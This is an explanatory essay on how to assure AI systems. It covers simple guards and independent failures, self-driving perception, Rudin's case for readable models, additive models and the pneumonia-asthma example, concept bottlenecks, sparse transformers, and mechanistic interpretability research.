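If two systems each fail once in 10,000 demands, it does not follow that both will fail together only once in 100 million, because multiplying the rates assumes that the failures are independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain why this assumption is wrong even for programs written by separate teams. Some inputs are harder than others, so a failure by one program is a sign that the input was hard and that the other may fail too. In experiments, using several versions improved reliability by much less than independence would imply. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) adds that a monitor may share sensors, internal states or clocks with the system it checks, so that one fault disables both. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any set of test cases would have included an accident in San Francisco in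 which a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw them under a self-driving taxi, which dragged the pedestrian several yards.

Multiplying the probabilities for the learned system and its guard is easier to defend when the guard is simple enough that it may have no faults at all, because whether its code contains a fault does not depend on how hard a particular input is. If the learned system fails once in 1,000 demands and there is a 1% chance that the guard is faulty, the chance that the system fails on a given demand and the guard is faulty is one in 100,000. This calculation applies only to failures that the guard can detect.

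### When the guard has to see the road

Self-driving cars are the hardest test of this approach. Bloomfield and Rushby say that such a car needs two models. A local model records where the road, the other vehicles and the pedestrians are, and a domain model describes how such things move, including braking distances and reaction times. Given both, conventional software can check whether a proposed manoeuvre is safe. The written braking rule, brake if g is less than 2v, is a small example of such a check. But Bloomfield and Rushby write that "it does no good to run safety checks against a faulty model", and if a network supplies g, the guard will repeat the network's mistakes.

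In March 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road. Its radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and classified her as a vehicle. The lidar, which measures distance with laser light, then alternated between "other" and "vehicle" before changing to "bicycle", "unknown" and "bicycle" again. Because the classification kept changing, the software never worked out her path. Even a perfectly written guard would have had no path to check if it used the same model of the scene. Uber combined its sensor data poorly, and newer cars do it better, but Bloomfield and Rushby say that nobody knows how to assure the better methods.

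They compare eight arrangements, of which these four show the main choices:

| Arrangement | Where the check gets its picture of the road | Assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional guard using the main system's model | The same learned perception | None |
| Conventional guard using a model built by several different networks | Learned perception that is less likely to fail all at once | Weak |
| Conventional backup with its own simple sensor | A direct measurement, such as radar distance | Strong, for the few hazards it can detect |
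| The second and third together | Both | Strong for the same few hazards, with fewer sudden interventions |

Automatic emergency braking is the obvious choice for the backup. As of June 2025, a US rule was due to make it standard on new cars and light trucks by September 2029. In *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) think engineers can provide strong assurance for it within a narrow range of conditions, such as forward collisions on highways below 80 miles per hour. They illustrate the layers with an object lying in the road. The main system classifies the object as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The emergency brake detects only an obstruction and stops the car hard, perhaps causing a rear-end collision. A cautious middle system would also have detected only an obstruction, but earlier, and would have changed lanes.

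Such a backup leaves many kinds of accident uncovered. In tests by the American Automobile Association, existing emergency brakes were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions and not at all effective against sideways collisions at intersections. A US study sorted 5.9 million accidents into 37 categories. San Francisco has reported dozens of cases of robotaxis obstructing emergency crews, and a guard that can only stop the car may make those worse. The paper also reports a counterargument that the cause of an emergency hardly matters in the last second, because the car can only brake or swerve. That is a good reason to keep the backup simple, but the backup still has to detect the emergency and choose correctly between braking and swerving. The paper suggests fitting several backups, each designed for one kind of driving, with an assured selector to switch between them.

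Bloomfield and Rushby's longer-term answer is to make the model itself more trustworthy. Most perception software works from the image to the objects that might have caused it. They would reverse this, following a theory of human perception called predictive processing. The car uses its model to predict the next sensor readings, compares the prediction with the actual readings, and corrects the model to reduce the error. A large error counts as a "surprise" and triggers a slower, more thorough process. For example, if a vehicle that the car has been tracking correctly suddenly vanishes from view, the slower process might infer that something undetected is blocking the view, such as a white truck against pale clouds. It would add the truck to the model, look for it in later images and move the car to another lane.

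This idea is attractive because the car gets a continuous measure of how well its model is working. Rushby also proposes testing the model separately from the driving. Testers would feed the car sensor data from a simulated world whose contents they know, then compare the model it builds with that world. They could then blur the lane markings until the two no longer agree. Rushby calls all this "highly speculative", and it would miss at least one kind of error. If the network never registers a pedestrian in dark clothes, the model predicts an empty road, the sensor software detects nothing there either, and there is no surprise. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) makes the more general point that better estimates of uncertainty cannot recover a hazard the model has no way to represent.

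Recent work has not closed this gap. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends structured models of the surroundings as a common basis for testing and guarding, but warns against treating them as certain, because sensor noise and unfamiliar conditions affect them too. Published guarantees can hide the problem. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025), a review of guarantees for computer-controlled physical systems, finds that researchers state their assumptions about perception less often when they guarantee safety than when they guarantee performance. A guarantee that a car will never hit a pedestrian it has detected may be correct, but it does not cover pedestrians the car fails to detect.

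### Tasks with and without a simple check

Guards work best when a direct measurement is enough to define safety and the system has a safe action to fall back on. The drone in its geofence meets both conditions, as does a factory robot that must stay inside a virtual cage. Designers can sometimes change a job so that it meets them too. For instance, a driverless shuttle bus on its own fenced track does not have to recognise pedestrians.

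Guards also work when an answer is hard to find but easy to check. A language model can write a program or a plan, and a conventional tool can test it against a specification. If the tool finds a failing case, the developer's system returns it to the model and asks for another attempt. As with machine-checked proofs, it does not matter how the model arrived at the answer that passes. This method suits a useful range of tasks, as long as the specification is right and the tool can handle the answer. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an aircraft with different left and right sides, which a simulator built for symmetrical aircraft might not handle.

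Much of what people ask of language models has no such check. Nobody can write down in advance what makes a letter to a customer or a piece of research correct, and a patient usually can't verify medical advice. The model's developer also has to deal with hazards that depend on a use somebody else will choose later. A guard on a model that rewrites text can't distinguish helping someone write in a second language from helping them plagiarise. Human reviewers are the usual substitute, but they tend either to ignore an automated system or to trust it completely.

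Developers often respond by training restrictions into the model itself. Bloomfield and Rushby welcome the improvement but give it little weight as assurance, because the model applies the restriction using the same interpretation of the request that it uses to answer. They prefer to have a separate model check the output, though they admit this provides only weak assurance. In 2024 they went too far in claiming that language models have no model of the world at all and are therefore completely unpredictable, even though the same paper allows that implicit models may emerge from training. Their case for outside checks does not depend on that claim, because an engineer cannot rely on an implicit model she cannot inspect.

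Bloomfield and Rushby also warn against taking comfort from a fall in everyday errors, using an example from Koopman. One system has 100 serious faults, each of which appears once in 100 million demands. Another has 100,000 serious faults, each of which appears once in 100 billion. Both systems fail about once in a million demands. After a billion demands, testers will have found practically every fault in the first system but only about 1% of those in the second. If language models are like the second system, as Bloomfield and Rushby suspect, developers can fix every failure they see for years and hardly change how often the serious ones happen.

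## The view that critical models should be built to be readable

A guard limits the harm an opaque component can do but doesn't make the component readable. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions people should start with a model they can read. She calls such models "interpretable", meaning that their makers have restricted their form so that people who know the field can follow how they reach an answer. A short list of rules would qualify, as would a points system like those doctors already use.

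Many developers instead train an opaque model and then build a second, simpler model to explain it. Rudin objects that if the second model always agreed with the first, nobody would need the first. For example, the rule "brake if g is less than 2v" perfectly explains the two-neuron braking network, so an engineer could replace the network with the rule. But if the second model disagrees with the first in one case in ten, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, and nobody knows which ones.

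Two models can also give the same answers for different reasons. COMPAS is a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated it with a simple model that used race, then accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin points out that age and criminal history correlate with race, so the simple model could use race even if COMPAS never does. She has similar doubts about feature attribution for images, which in one case highlighted nearly the same pixels as evidence for "Siberian husky" and for "transverse flute".

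Rudin's argument works best against explanations meant to replace a whole model. An engineer may want something narrower, such as a proof that the trained braking network always brakes when the speed is 20 metres per second and the gap is under 39 metres. That statement is completely faithful to the network but can't replace it. But a developer who offers a general explanation of an opaque model still has to answer Rudin's question of why the model has to be opaque.

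### Accuracy on tabular data

The usual answer is that opaque models are more accurate. Rudin calls this a myth for tabular data, where each row is a case and each column is a meaningful measurement such as age or blood pressure. Her best-known example is a model that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years:

- If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
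- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A program called CORELS learned these rules from records in Broward County, Florida. It searches for the list that minimises the share of wrong predictions plus a penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01, it adds a rule only if that lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. On the Florida data, the three rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If clerks mistype 1% of those entries, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one mistake.

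Experts designed COMPAS by hand, so matching it doesn't show that three rules can match the best learned model. Rudin has better evidence from a 2018 credit-scoring competition run by the company FICO. The organisers told entrants to build a black box and then explain it, but readable models performed just as well as the black boxes, and one that Rudin had worked on won a prize. When she helped predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. The team gained much more by reading the models to find mistakes in the data, then training again.

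Rudin also has a theory about why readable models so often do well. When data is limited, many different models usually fit it about equally well, and if there are enough of them, at least one is probably simple. This is plausible, but it doesn't guarantee a simple model for any particular task, and finding one can take a lot of computation. In *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), she and David Carlson doubt that a high-stakes decision ever needs a black box. She was more cautious in her 2018 paper, where she said she hadn't yet come across such a case in her work on healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance. Much of the data in those fields comes in tables, and her comparisons are now at least eight years old.

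### A sum of curves

One kind of readable model can capture more detail than a few rules. An additive model gives each input its own curve, reads a number off each curve and adds the numbers up:

score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the inputs, f₁ to fₙ are the curves, and β₀ is a fixed starting value. Training determines the shapes of the curves. The braking rule is a small additive model in which the score is 2v − g and a positive score triggers braking. Its two curves are straight lines, but a trained curve can bend to fit the data.

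In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) trained additive models on the records of 14,199 patients with pneumonia, about 11% of whom died. They wanted to estimate each patient's risk of death, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. To turn a score into a probability, they used

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score)).

A starting value of −2.20 corresponds to a risk of 10%. Their curve for age subtracts about 0.27 for patients under 50 and adds about 0.35 at age 86. A temperature above 41.5°C adds at least 1. With every other curve at zero, three patients would come out roughly like this:

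| Patient | Start | Age | Temperature | Score | Risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 40, no fever | −2.20 | −0.27 | 0 | −2.47 | 8% |
| Aged 40, 42°C | −2.20 | −0.27 | +1.00 | −1.47 | 19% |
| Aged 86, 42°C | −2.20 | +0.35 | +1.00 | −0.85 | 30% |

A doctor can see exactly why the third patient's risk is higher than the second's. She can also check whether the whole age curve makes sense for patients she hasn't met. This explanation is perfectly faithful because the model computes the risk by doing these additions.

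Some inputs matter in combination. Cancer, for instance, raised the risk most in the youngest patients. The researchers therefore added ten terms that each depended on two inputs and could be shown as heat maps, which brought the model to 56 terms. They measured accuracy as the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. The readable model scored 0.858, compared with 0.849 and 0.846 for two opaque methods that combine many decision trees. In the 1990s, neural networks had beaten a simpler statistical method by about 0.02 on the same data, which would put the networks about level with the readable model.

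Models become harder to read as the number of inputs grows. Caruana and colleagues used the same method to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, with 3,956 inputs. The model again matched the best opaque method, but it had more than 4,000 terms, so the researchers showed only the six that contributed most for each of three patients. This explains individual predictions well, but nobody can check a model of that size by reading every curve.

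### Why asthma looked protective

In the mid-1990s, a research project had trained several kinds of model on the pneumonia data to decide which patients to admit, and neural networks were the most accurate. One of the other methods produced readable rules, including one that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia.

The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma and pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek help sooner. The hospital needed to know who would be in danger without care, but the records showed who survived after receiving it.

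Suppose that 5% of these patients die with intensive care and 20% would die without it. A model trained on the records learns the 5%, classifies them as low risk and recommends sending them home, where 20% die. An ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the problem, because the patients in the test data had received intensive care too. Correcting the model would even lower its accuracy on that test.

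The researchers assumed the neural networks had learned the same pattern, and could have repaired it, for example by removing asthma from the inputs and retraining. But they rejected the networks for a less accurate method that people could read, because they had no way of knowing what else in the networks needed repair. If pregnant women also received more intensive treatment, a network might have learned to recommend sending them home too.

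The 2015 model learned the asthma pattern again, but this time the researchers could see it on a graph and fix it by setting the curve to zero or redrawing it. If asthma took 0.3 off the score, for example, setting the curve to zero would raise the third patient's estimated risk from 24% back to 30%. The model also showed a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, possibly for the same reason. One readable model can leave out a problem that another reveals. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a conference talk, says nobody noticed those patterns in the 1990s because the old rule-based system had no rules about chest pain or heart disease.

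The model makes a faulty curve visible, but a doctor still has to recognise that it is wrong and check the repair. Caruana (2022) says that the unrepaired model suits health insurers, who want to predict what will happen under normal care, but needs repair before anyone uses it to choose a treatment. The curves show correlations, and their shapes can change if someone adds or removes a related input, so zeroing the asthma curve may leave some of the pattern in the curves for related conditions.

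### Networks with named concepts

An additive model of a photograph would be useless because it would need a curve for every pixel, and no single pixel means anything. Rudin accepts that deep neural networks have a large advantage on images, so she wants to build readable steps into them. One of her group's networks compares parts of a picture with parts of its training pictures, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow, and adds up the similarities. She reports that it is about as accurate as the opaque networks it is based on. The comparison with the sparrow's head is part of the computation, but a learned network still determines what counts as similar.

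A concept bottleneck is a more general design. The first part of the network converts the input into scores for concepts that people have named, and the second part uses those scores to produce the answer. A pedestrian detector might have to score "legs", "upright posture" and "wheels" before deciding. An engineer could see that it had missed the legs, correct that score by hand and watch the decision change.

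People first have to choose the concepts. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that strict bottlenecks often lose accuracy because the chosen concepts leave out something the task needs. If developers add a channel for the missing information, part of the answer no longer comes from named concepts. A concept can also carry information that its name doesn't suggest. For example, a "sports" score can also encode gender. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) replaces the fixed list of concepts with a written caption and trains a separate classifier on the caption alone, so that no other information can reach the classifier.

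The largest recent attempt is Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights from the company Guide Labs. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues labelled more than a trillion words and word fragments of training text with over 33,000 concepts (*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, 2026). Just before the model produces its output, it splits its internal state into the named concepts, about three times as many unnamed ones, and a remainder. The score for each possible word is exactly the sum of the contributions from these three parts. In the later stages of training, the developers limited the model to 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts at a time.

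In a blind test, people rated the concept names 3.98 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people. The two kinds of concept together accounted for about 88% of the model's output scores, including the contribution of unnamed concepts. The researchers tried removing the remainder, but put it back because the model became much less capable. Madsen and colleagues don't claim to have made the entire model understandable. Most of its layers come before the bottleneck, so an engineer can learn that a concept such as "state elections" contributed to a word without learning why the model treated the concept as relevant.

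### Transformers with few connections

A more radical approach is to make the inside of the network simple enough to trace. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to continue Python code. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. An ordinary "dense" transformer uses nearly all its weights, so each neuron can affect many others.

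The researchers then looked for circuits, sets of connected parts that carry out one identifiable step. They wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of parts that could still do it when every other part was frozen at its average value. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well. When they disabled a circuit and left the rest of the network alone, the model did much worse on the task.

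In one task, the model must close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes, which are neurons or channels that pass numbers between layers, and 9 connections. One neuron detects quotation marks. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later part of the network uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text.

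Another circuit, with 7 nodes and 4 connections, determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. Two opening brackets among 10 symbols give an average of 0.2, but among 100 symbols only 0.02. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would fail to close a long nested list properly, and it did. Dense models of similar ability failed too. Reading the trained network let the researchers correctly predict its behaviour on inputs they hadn't tried, which is what an engineer wants from an explanation.

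Gao and colleagues studied only three circuits this closely, at about a day's work each. They chose these circuits because they looked simple. The parts involved in the bracket task also had hundreds of other connections, so the explanation covers only part of what they do. A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as a dense model of similar ability, both to train and to run, and the researchers think models of this kind are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. They also had trouble keeping models readable beyond a few tens of millions of non-zero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey from November, still lists both problems.

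Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked how much of a weight-sparse model people could understand without choosing a task first. They removed one weight at a time, had a language model write a short rule for when that weight mattered, and tested the rule on new text. They found reliable rules for 15% of the non-zero weights in OpenAI's sparse model and 9.6% in another sparse model, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. Sparsity helped, but they found no reliable rule for 85% of the non-zero weights in OpenAI's model. Some of those weights may have several uses that one rule can't capture.

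Limiting the number of active neurons may require fewer resources. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories with 8,192 neurons in the main part of each layer, only eight of which could be active at once. They had a language model describe each neuron and then use the description to predict when the neuron would respond. Its predictions were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in a dense model that predicted text equally well and 50% for guessing. Given a sentence about a hungry boy looking for something, 11 neurons were enough to predict "eat" almost as confidently as the full model. Cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 required only about 2.3 times as many neurons in total to keep the same performance. It is unknown whether this works for a model that can do more than write children's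 stories.

### What readability costs today

Critics of Rudin's position can say that nobody has built a readable model that matches large networks on images or language. The 2026 results support them on language, although the gap is smaller than it would have been a few years ago. These are Steerling-8B's average test scores next to those of other small models that anyone can download:

| Model | Before instruction training (%) | After instruction training (%) |
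|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The two columns use different sets of tests. Madsen and colleagues emphasise that before instruction training, which teaches a model to follow requests, Steerling was within about 10% of comparable models. Afterwards it was about a quarter below the average of the five others in the table. Readability is only part of the reason, because the other models were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. In smaller experiments comparing models with and without the concept step, the researchers found only a small penalty that did not grow with scale. But Steerling is readable only near its output and is still well behind the better small models. The OpenAI models are readable much further inside, but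 they are too expensive for most practical purposes.

Engineers can already use readable models for safety functions that rely on a modest number of meaningful measurements, such as estimating a patient's risk from test results or predicting equipment failures from inspection records. An additive model could also learn when to apply an emergency brake from speed, radar distance and how wet the road is. An engineer could then check that the model's curve for speed never falls. If the model has no paired terms, that one check covers every combination of distance and wetness, which no amount of testing could do for an opaque network. Such a model could also serve as the guard for a less readable one.

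Rudin proposes that anyone who introduces an opaque model for a high-stakes decision should have to report how accurate the readable alternatives were. That would be a sensible requirement for a safety case, especially since her own comparisons are getting old. For a function that starts from a camera image or a page of text, developers today would usually have to report that the readable alternative was less accurate, or that it was readable only after a network had identified what was in the picture. A concept bottleneck can show an engineer that a car failed to brake because the network scored "legs" as absent, but not why the network missed them.

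## The view that trained networks can be read as programs can

To find out why a network missed the legs, an engineer would have to follow the computation through the weights. Chris Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), argues that people can learn to do this because they already do something similar with conventional software. A compiler turns source code into a binary, a long string of numbers that a processor can run. The names and comments usually disappear on the way, but reverse engineers can often work out what the program does anyway. Olah matches the two kinds of software like this:

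| Compiled program | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Binary | Weights |
| Processor that runs the binary | Architecture, the arrangement of layers and operations |
| Contents of memory while the program runs | Activations |
| Variable | Feature |

A feature is something in the input or task that a network represents, such as a curve or a city's name. Olah considers finding the features the central task. An engineer needs to know what a weight connects to understand it, just as a programmer needs to know what x and y stand for to understand a line of code such as `y = x + 5`.

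Researchers call this approach mechanistic interpretability. The 2024 review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* describes the aim as a complete specification of what a network computes, possibly as explicit as pseudocode (the outline programmers write before the real code).

### What a binary has that a network lacks

The comparison helps most with the problem of size. A camera can produce far more images than anyone could test, but many conventional programs also accept too many inputs to test. Engineers cope because the code is a short description of what the program does on every input. Someone who has read "brake if g is less than 2v" does not need to try every gap and speed. A network's weights are also a finite description of its behaviour on every possible image, and engineers could use them in the same way if people can learn to read them. Olah expects reading them to be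 at least as hard as reverse engineering a large, complicated program, and warns people not to expect short explanations.

The comparison is weaker in two places. Someone reverse engineering a binary is looking for functions and loops that people wrote and a compiler translated by known rules, whereas nobody wrote a network's weights. Also, most bytes in a conventional program's memory hold one thing at a time, while many neurons respond to several unrelated things. One possible explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron that responds to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. If a neuron that responds to five things feeds another that responds to five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

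Olah accepts that the whole approach depends on splitting activations into parts that people can understand separately. The comparison with a binary can't show whether anyone can do that with real networks.

### Ten neurons that detect curves

Olah and colleagues made three claims that they called speculative: networks consist of features that people can understand, weights connect these features into circuits, and similar features and circuits form in different networks. Their best evidence came from InceptionV1, a 2014 network that sorts photographs into categories such as breeds of dog. Although nobody trained it to find curves, ten neurons in one of its early layers respond to them, each most strongly to curves facing a different direction.

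Cammarata, Goh and colleagues studied these neurons closely in *Curve Detectors* (2020). They had a program repeatedly adjust an image to raise a neuron's activation, and it produced a curve every time. They also looked at photographs that activated the neurons, though such photographs can be misleading. Many of the photographs that most activated one neuron showed clocks, so it could have been a clock detector. The researchers traced which neurons in the previous layer had contributed, and found that the neuron was responding to the clocks' curves.

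Nick Cammarata then sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing how strongly that neuron had responded to each. Strong responses nearly always came from curves. Most responses were weak, though, and when he weighted each image by the strength of the response, curves and imperfect curves made up only 55% of the total. The researchers attributed the rest to noisy images and to faint curves that Cammarata had missed. They are probably right about many of these images, because tracing the contributions revealed faint curves in them, but it remains uncertain how much of the neuron's total response comes from curves.

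Drawing artificial curves gave the researchers more control. Some of these drawings raised a neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average. But barely visible changes to a curve sometimes moved the activation by several standard deviations, a weakness an engineer would want to know about in a pedestrian detector.

The researchers could also see how the network detects a curve. Each of the ten neurons gets most of its input from simpler curve and line detectors in the layer before. A 5 by 5 grid of weights connects it to each of these detectors, with one weight for each nearby position in the image. When the neuron and the earlier detector prefer the same direction, the large positive weights lie along a curve, so the neuron adds up evidence for short pieces of curve where a longer curve would pass. Earlier detectors for the opposite direction have negative weights in those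 places, so they count as evidence against the curve.

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested this reading by setting all the weights of a new set of curve detectors by hand, using only their understanding of how the trained ones worked. *Curve Circuits* reports that the handmade neurons approximated the trained ones across a range of sizes and directions. This is good evidence that they had understood the main algorithm, but it is incomplete because the trained network also has many small weights whose role they could not explain. They had also missed some curve detectors. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports additional ones, found with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to split activations into many features.

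The team expected to spend a week on the ten neurons but spent months. They say they understood the basics at first glance and spent most of the time on details, though a safety engineer may need those details.

### A network that adds on a circle

Curve detectors are a small part of a network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) tried to explain a whole network, a transformer with about 227,000 weights. It takes two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and adds them modulo 113, giving the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. For 100 and 20, the sum is 120 and the answer is 7.

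They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. At first it memorised those pairs and did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it became almost perfect on pairs it had not been trained on. Researchers call this delayed improvement "grokking", and Nanda and colleagues wanted to know what had changed inside the network.

Their explanation is that the network treats numbers as positions on a circle, like the hours on a clock. A meeting that starts at 10 and lasts three hours ends at 1, an example from Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*. On a clock, each hour is a turn of 30 degrees. In general, each step is a turn of

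w = 2πk / P

where P is the modulus and k is a whole number, the number of times that counting from 0 to P goes round the circle. The clock has P = 12 and k = 1. The network turns a number a into two waves, cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b. It can then combine them using two formulas from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

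For the meeting, a is 10, with a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of −0.87, and b is 3, with a cosine of 0 and a sine of 1. The formulas give 0.87 and 0.5, which are the cosine and sine of 30 degrees, the position of 1 o'clock. Finally, the network scores every possible answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

This score is 1 if a + b − c is zero or a multiple of P, and lower otherwise. On the clock, the score is 1 for c = 1, 0.87 for c = 2 and −1 for c = 7.

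A score of 0.87 for a wrong answer is rather close to 1, and with 113 numbers on the circle the nearest wrong answer would score 0.998. The network gets round this by using five values of k and adding the results. Each value puts different numbers next to each other, so a wrong answer that does well on one circle usually does badly on another. These are the scores for 100 + 20, where the right answer is 7:

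| k | c = 7 | c = 8 | c = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 1.00 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1.00 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1.00 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1.00 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5.00 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

With k = 14 alone, 15 and 7 would get nearly the same score, but with all five waves their scores are far apart. The trained network gives the five waves somewhat different weights, so its actual scores differ from these totals.

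Nanda and colleagues found that a weighted sum of five cosine waves accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's 1.4 million output scores. They also tested the account by interfering with the network. Removing any one of the five waves from the output scores raised the network's error sharply. Removing everything except the five lowered the error by 70%, so the rest had been slightly harmful noise. They also wrote formulas for 433 of the 512 neurons in the middle layer, each using a single value of k. Replacing those neurons' activations with the formulas' values raised the error by only 3% and did not change the accuracy.

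The researchers also measured at each stage of training how much the network relied on the five waves. They found that it built the general method between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, while its test results hardly changed, so the test results alone would not have revealed this progress. But the measurement required knowing which waves the finished network would use, and the researchers could not have predicted when the results would improve.

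### Competing explanations of the same sum

Zhong and colleagues then trained similar networks to add modulo 59, and found that some of them used a different method. Instead of adding the two angles, such a network averages the two points on the circle, which usually gives a point somewhere inside it. All pairs with the same answer have their averages on one line through the centre, so the network can identify the answer from the line. Zhong and colleagues called this method the Pizza, because the regions for different answers look like slices, and called the earlier one the Clock. The Pizza's score for a candidate is

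|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor is zero when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, 1 and 7 average to the centre, and so do 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. The network needs several circles to make up for this. One network got 32.8% of sums right when the researchers restricted it to a single circle, and 91.4% with three circles. The Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in that network's scores on each circle, compared with 75% for the Clock formula.

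If small changes in a network's design can change its method, engineers can't assume that an explanation will still apply after they retrain. Attempts to generalise the Clock also had problems. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, describe how *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended it to other operations, including shuffling a list. Another team then examined the workings of networks trained on shuffling under the same conditions and found a different method.

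McCracken and colleagues think all the networks trained on modular addition follow one general plan. Each value of k narrows the answer down to a group of candidates that are close together on its circle, and the right answer is the candidate that all the groups share. They compare this with the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about whole numbers. For example, 10 is the only whole number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13.

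In December, several of the same researchers went further in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), concluding that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice". They downloaded two of the networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained, one said to use the Clock and the other the Pizza, and found that both arranged their inputs in the same disc, which is the arrangement averaging would produce.

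If they are right, the middle step in the best-known complete explanation of a trained network was wrong for almost three years. The circles and the sum of cosines are still correct, because both methods end with cos(w(a + b − c)). The earlier tests did not expose the mistake for the same reason. Removing waves from the final scores shows which waves matter, but reveals little about how the network combined them. A safety engineer could have used either explanation to predict the network's answers, but the wrong one could have misled her if she had wanted to change the middle step.

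### Turning an explanation into a proof

People can disagree for years about whether an explanation is good enough, so some researchers use explanations to prove claims about networks. In a compact proof, a program takes the network's weights and an explanation of how the network works, and returns an accuracy the network is guaranteed to reach. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends judging explanations this way, because a better explanation should allow a shorter proof or a higher guaranteed accuracy.

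Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on 151 very small transformers, each with about 8,300 weights. Each network had to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. It does this using attention, the step that sets how much a transformer takes from each position in its input. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller, and the network then copies whichever number gets the most. The number 63 gets about 98% of the attention when the other three are 10, 20 and 60, but only about 53% when they are all 62.

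There are 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to try them all. This gave Gross and colleagues an exact result to compare with proofs that use the explanation:

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Use part of the explanation | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use nearly all of it | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof relies on a mathematical result about these networks. If a network is right on certain lists containing at most three different numbers, it must also be right on related lists containing four. Using this result cuts the work by a factor of about four million but loses less than five percentage points.

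The third proof is shorter still, but it treats some parts of the network as simpler than they are, so it has to assume that whatever the explanation leaves out does as much damage as possible. In practice, the small errors mostly cancel, but nobody could prove that without doing the full calculation. The problem could be much worse in a deeper network. If each of 20 layers might double an error, the proof has to allow for an error a million times larger at the end, even if no error ever grows that much. For some proofs of this kind, the guaranteed accuracy was practically zero.

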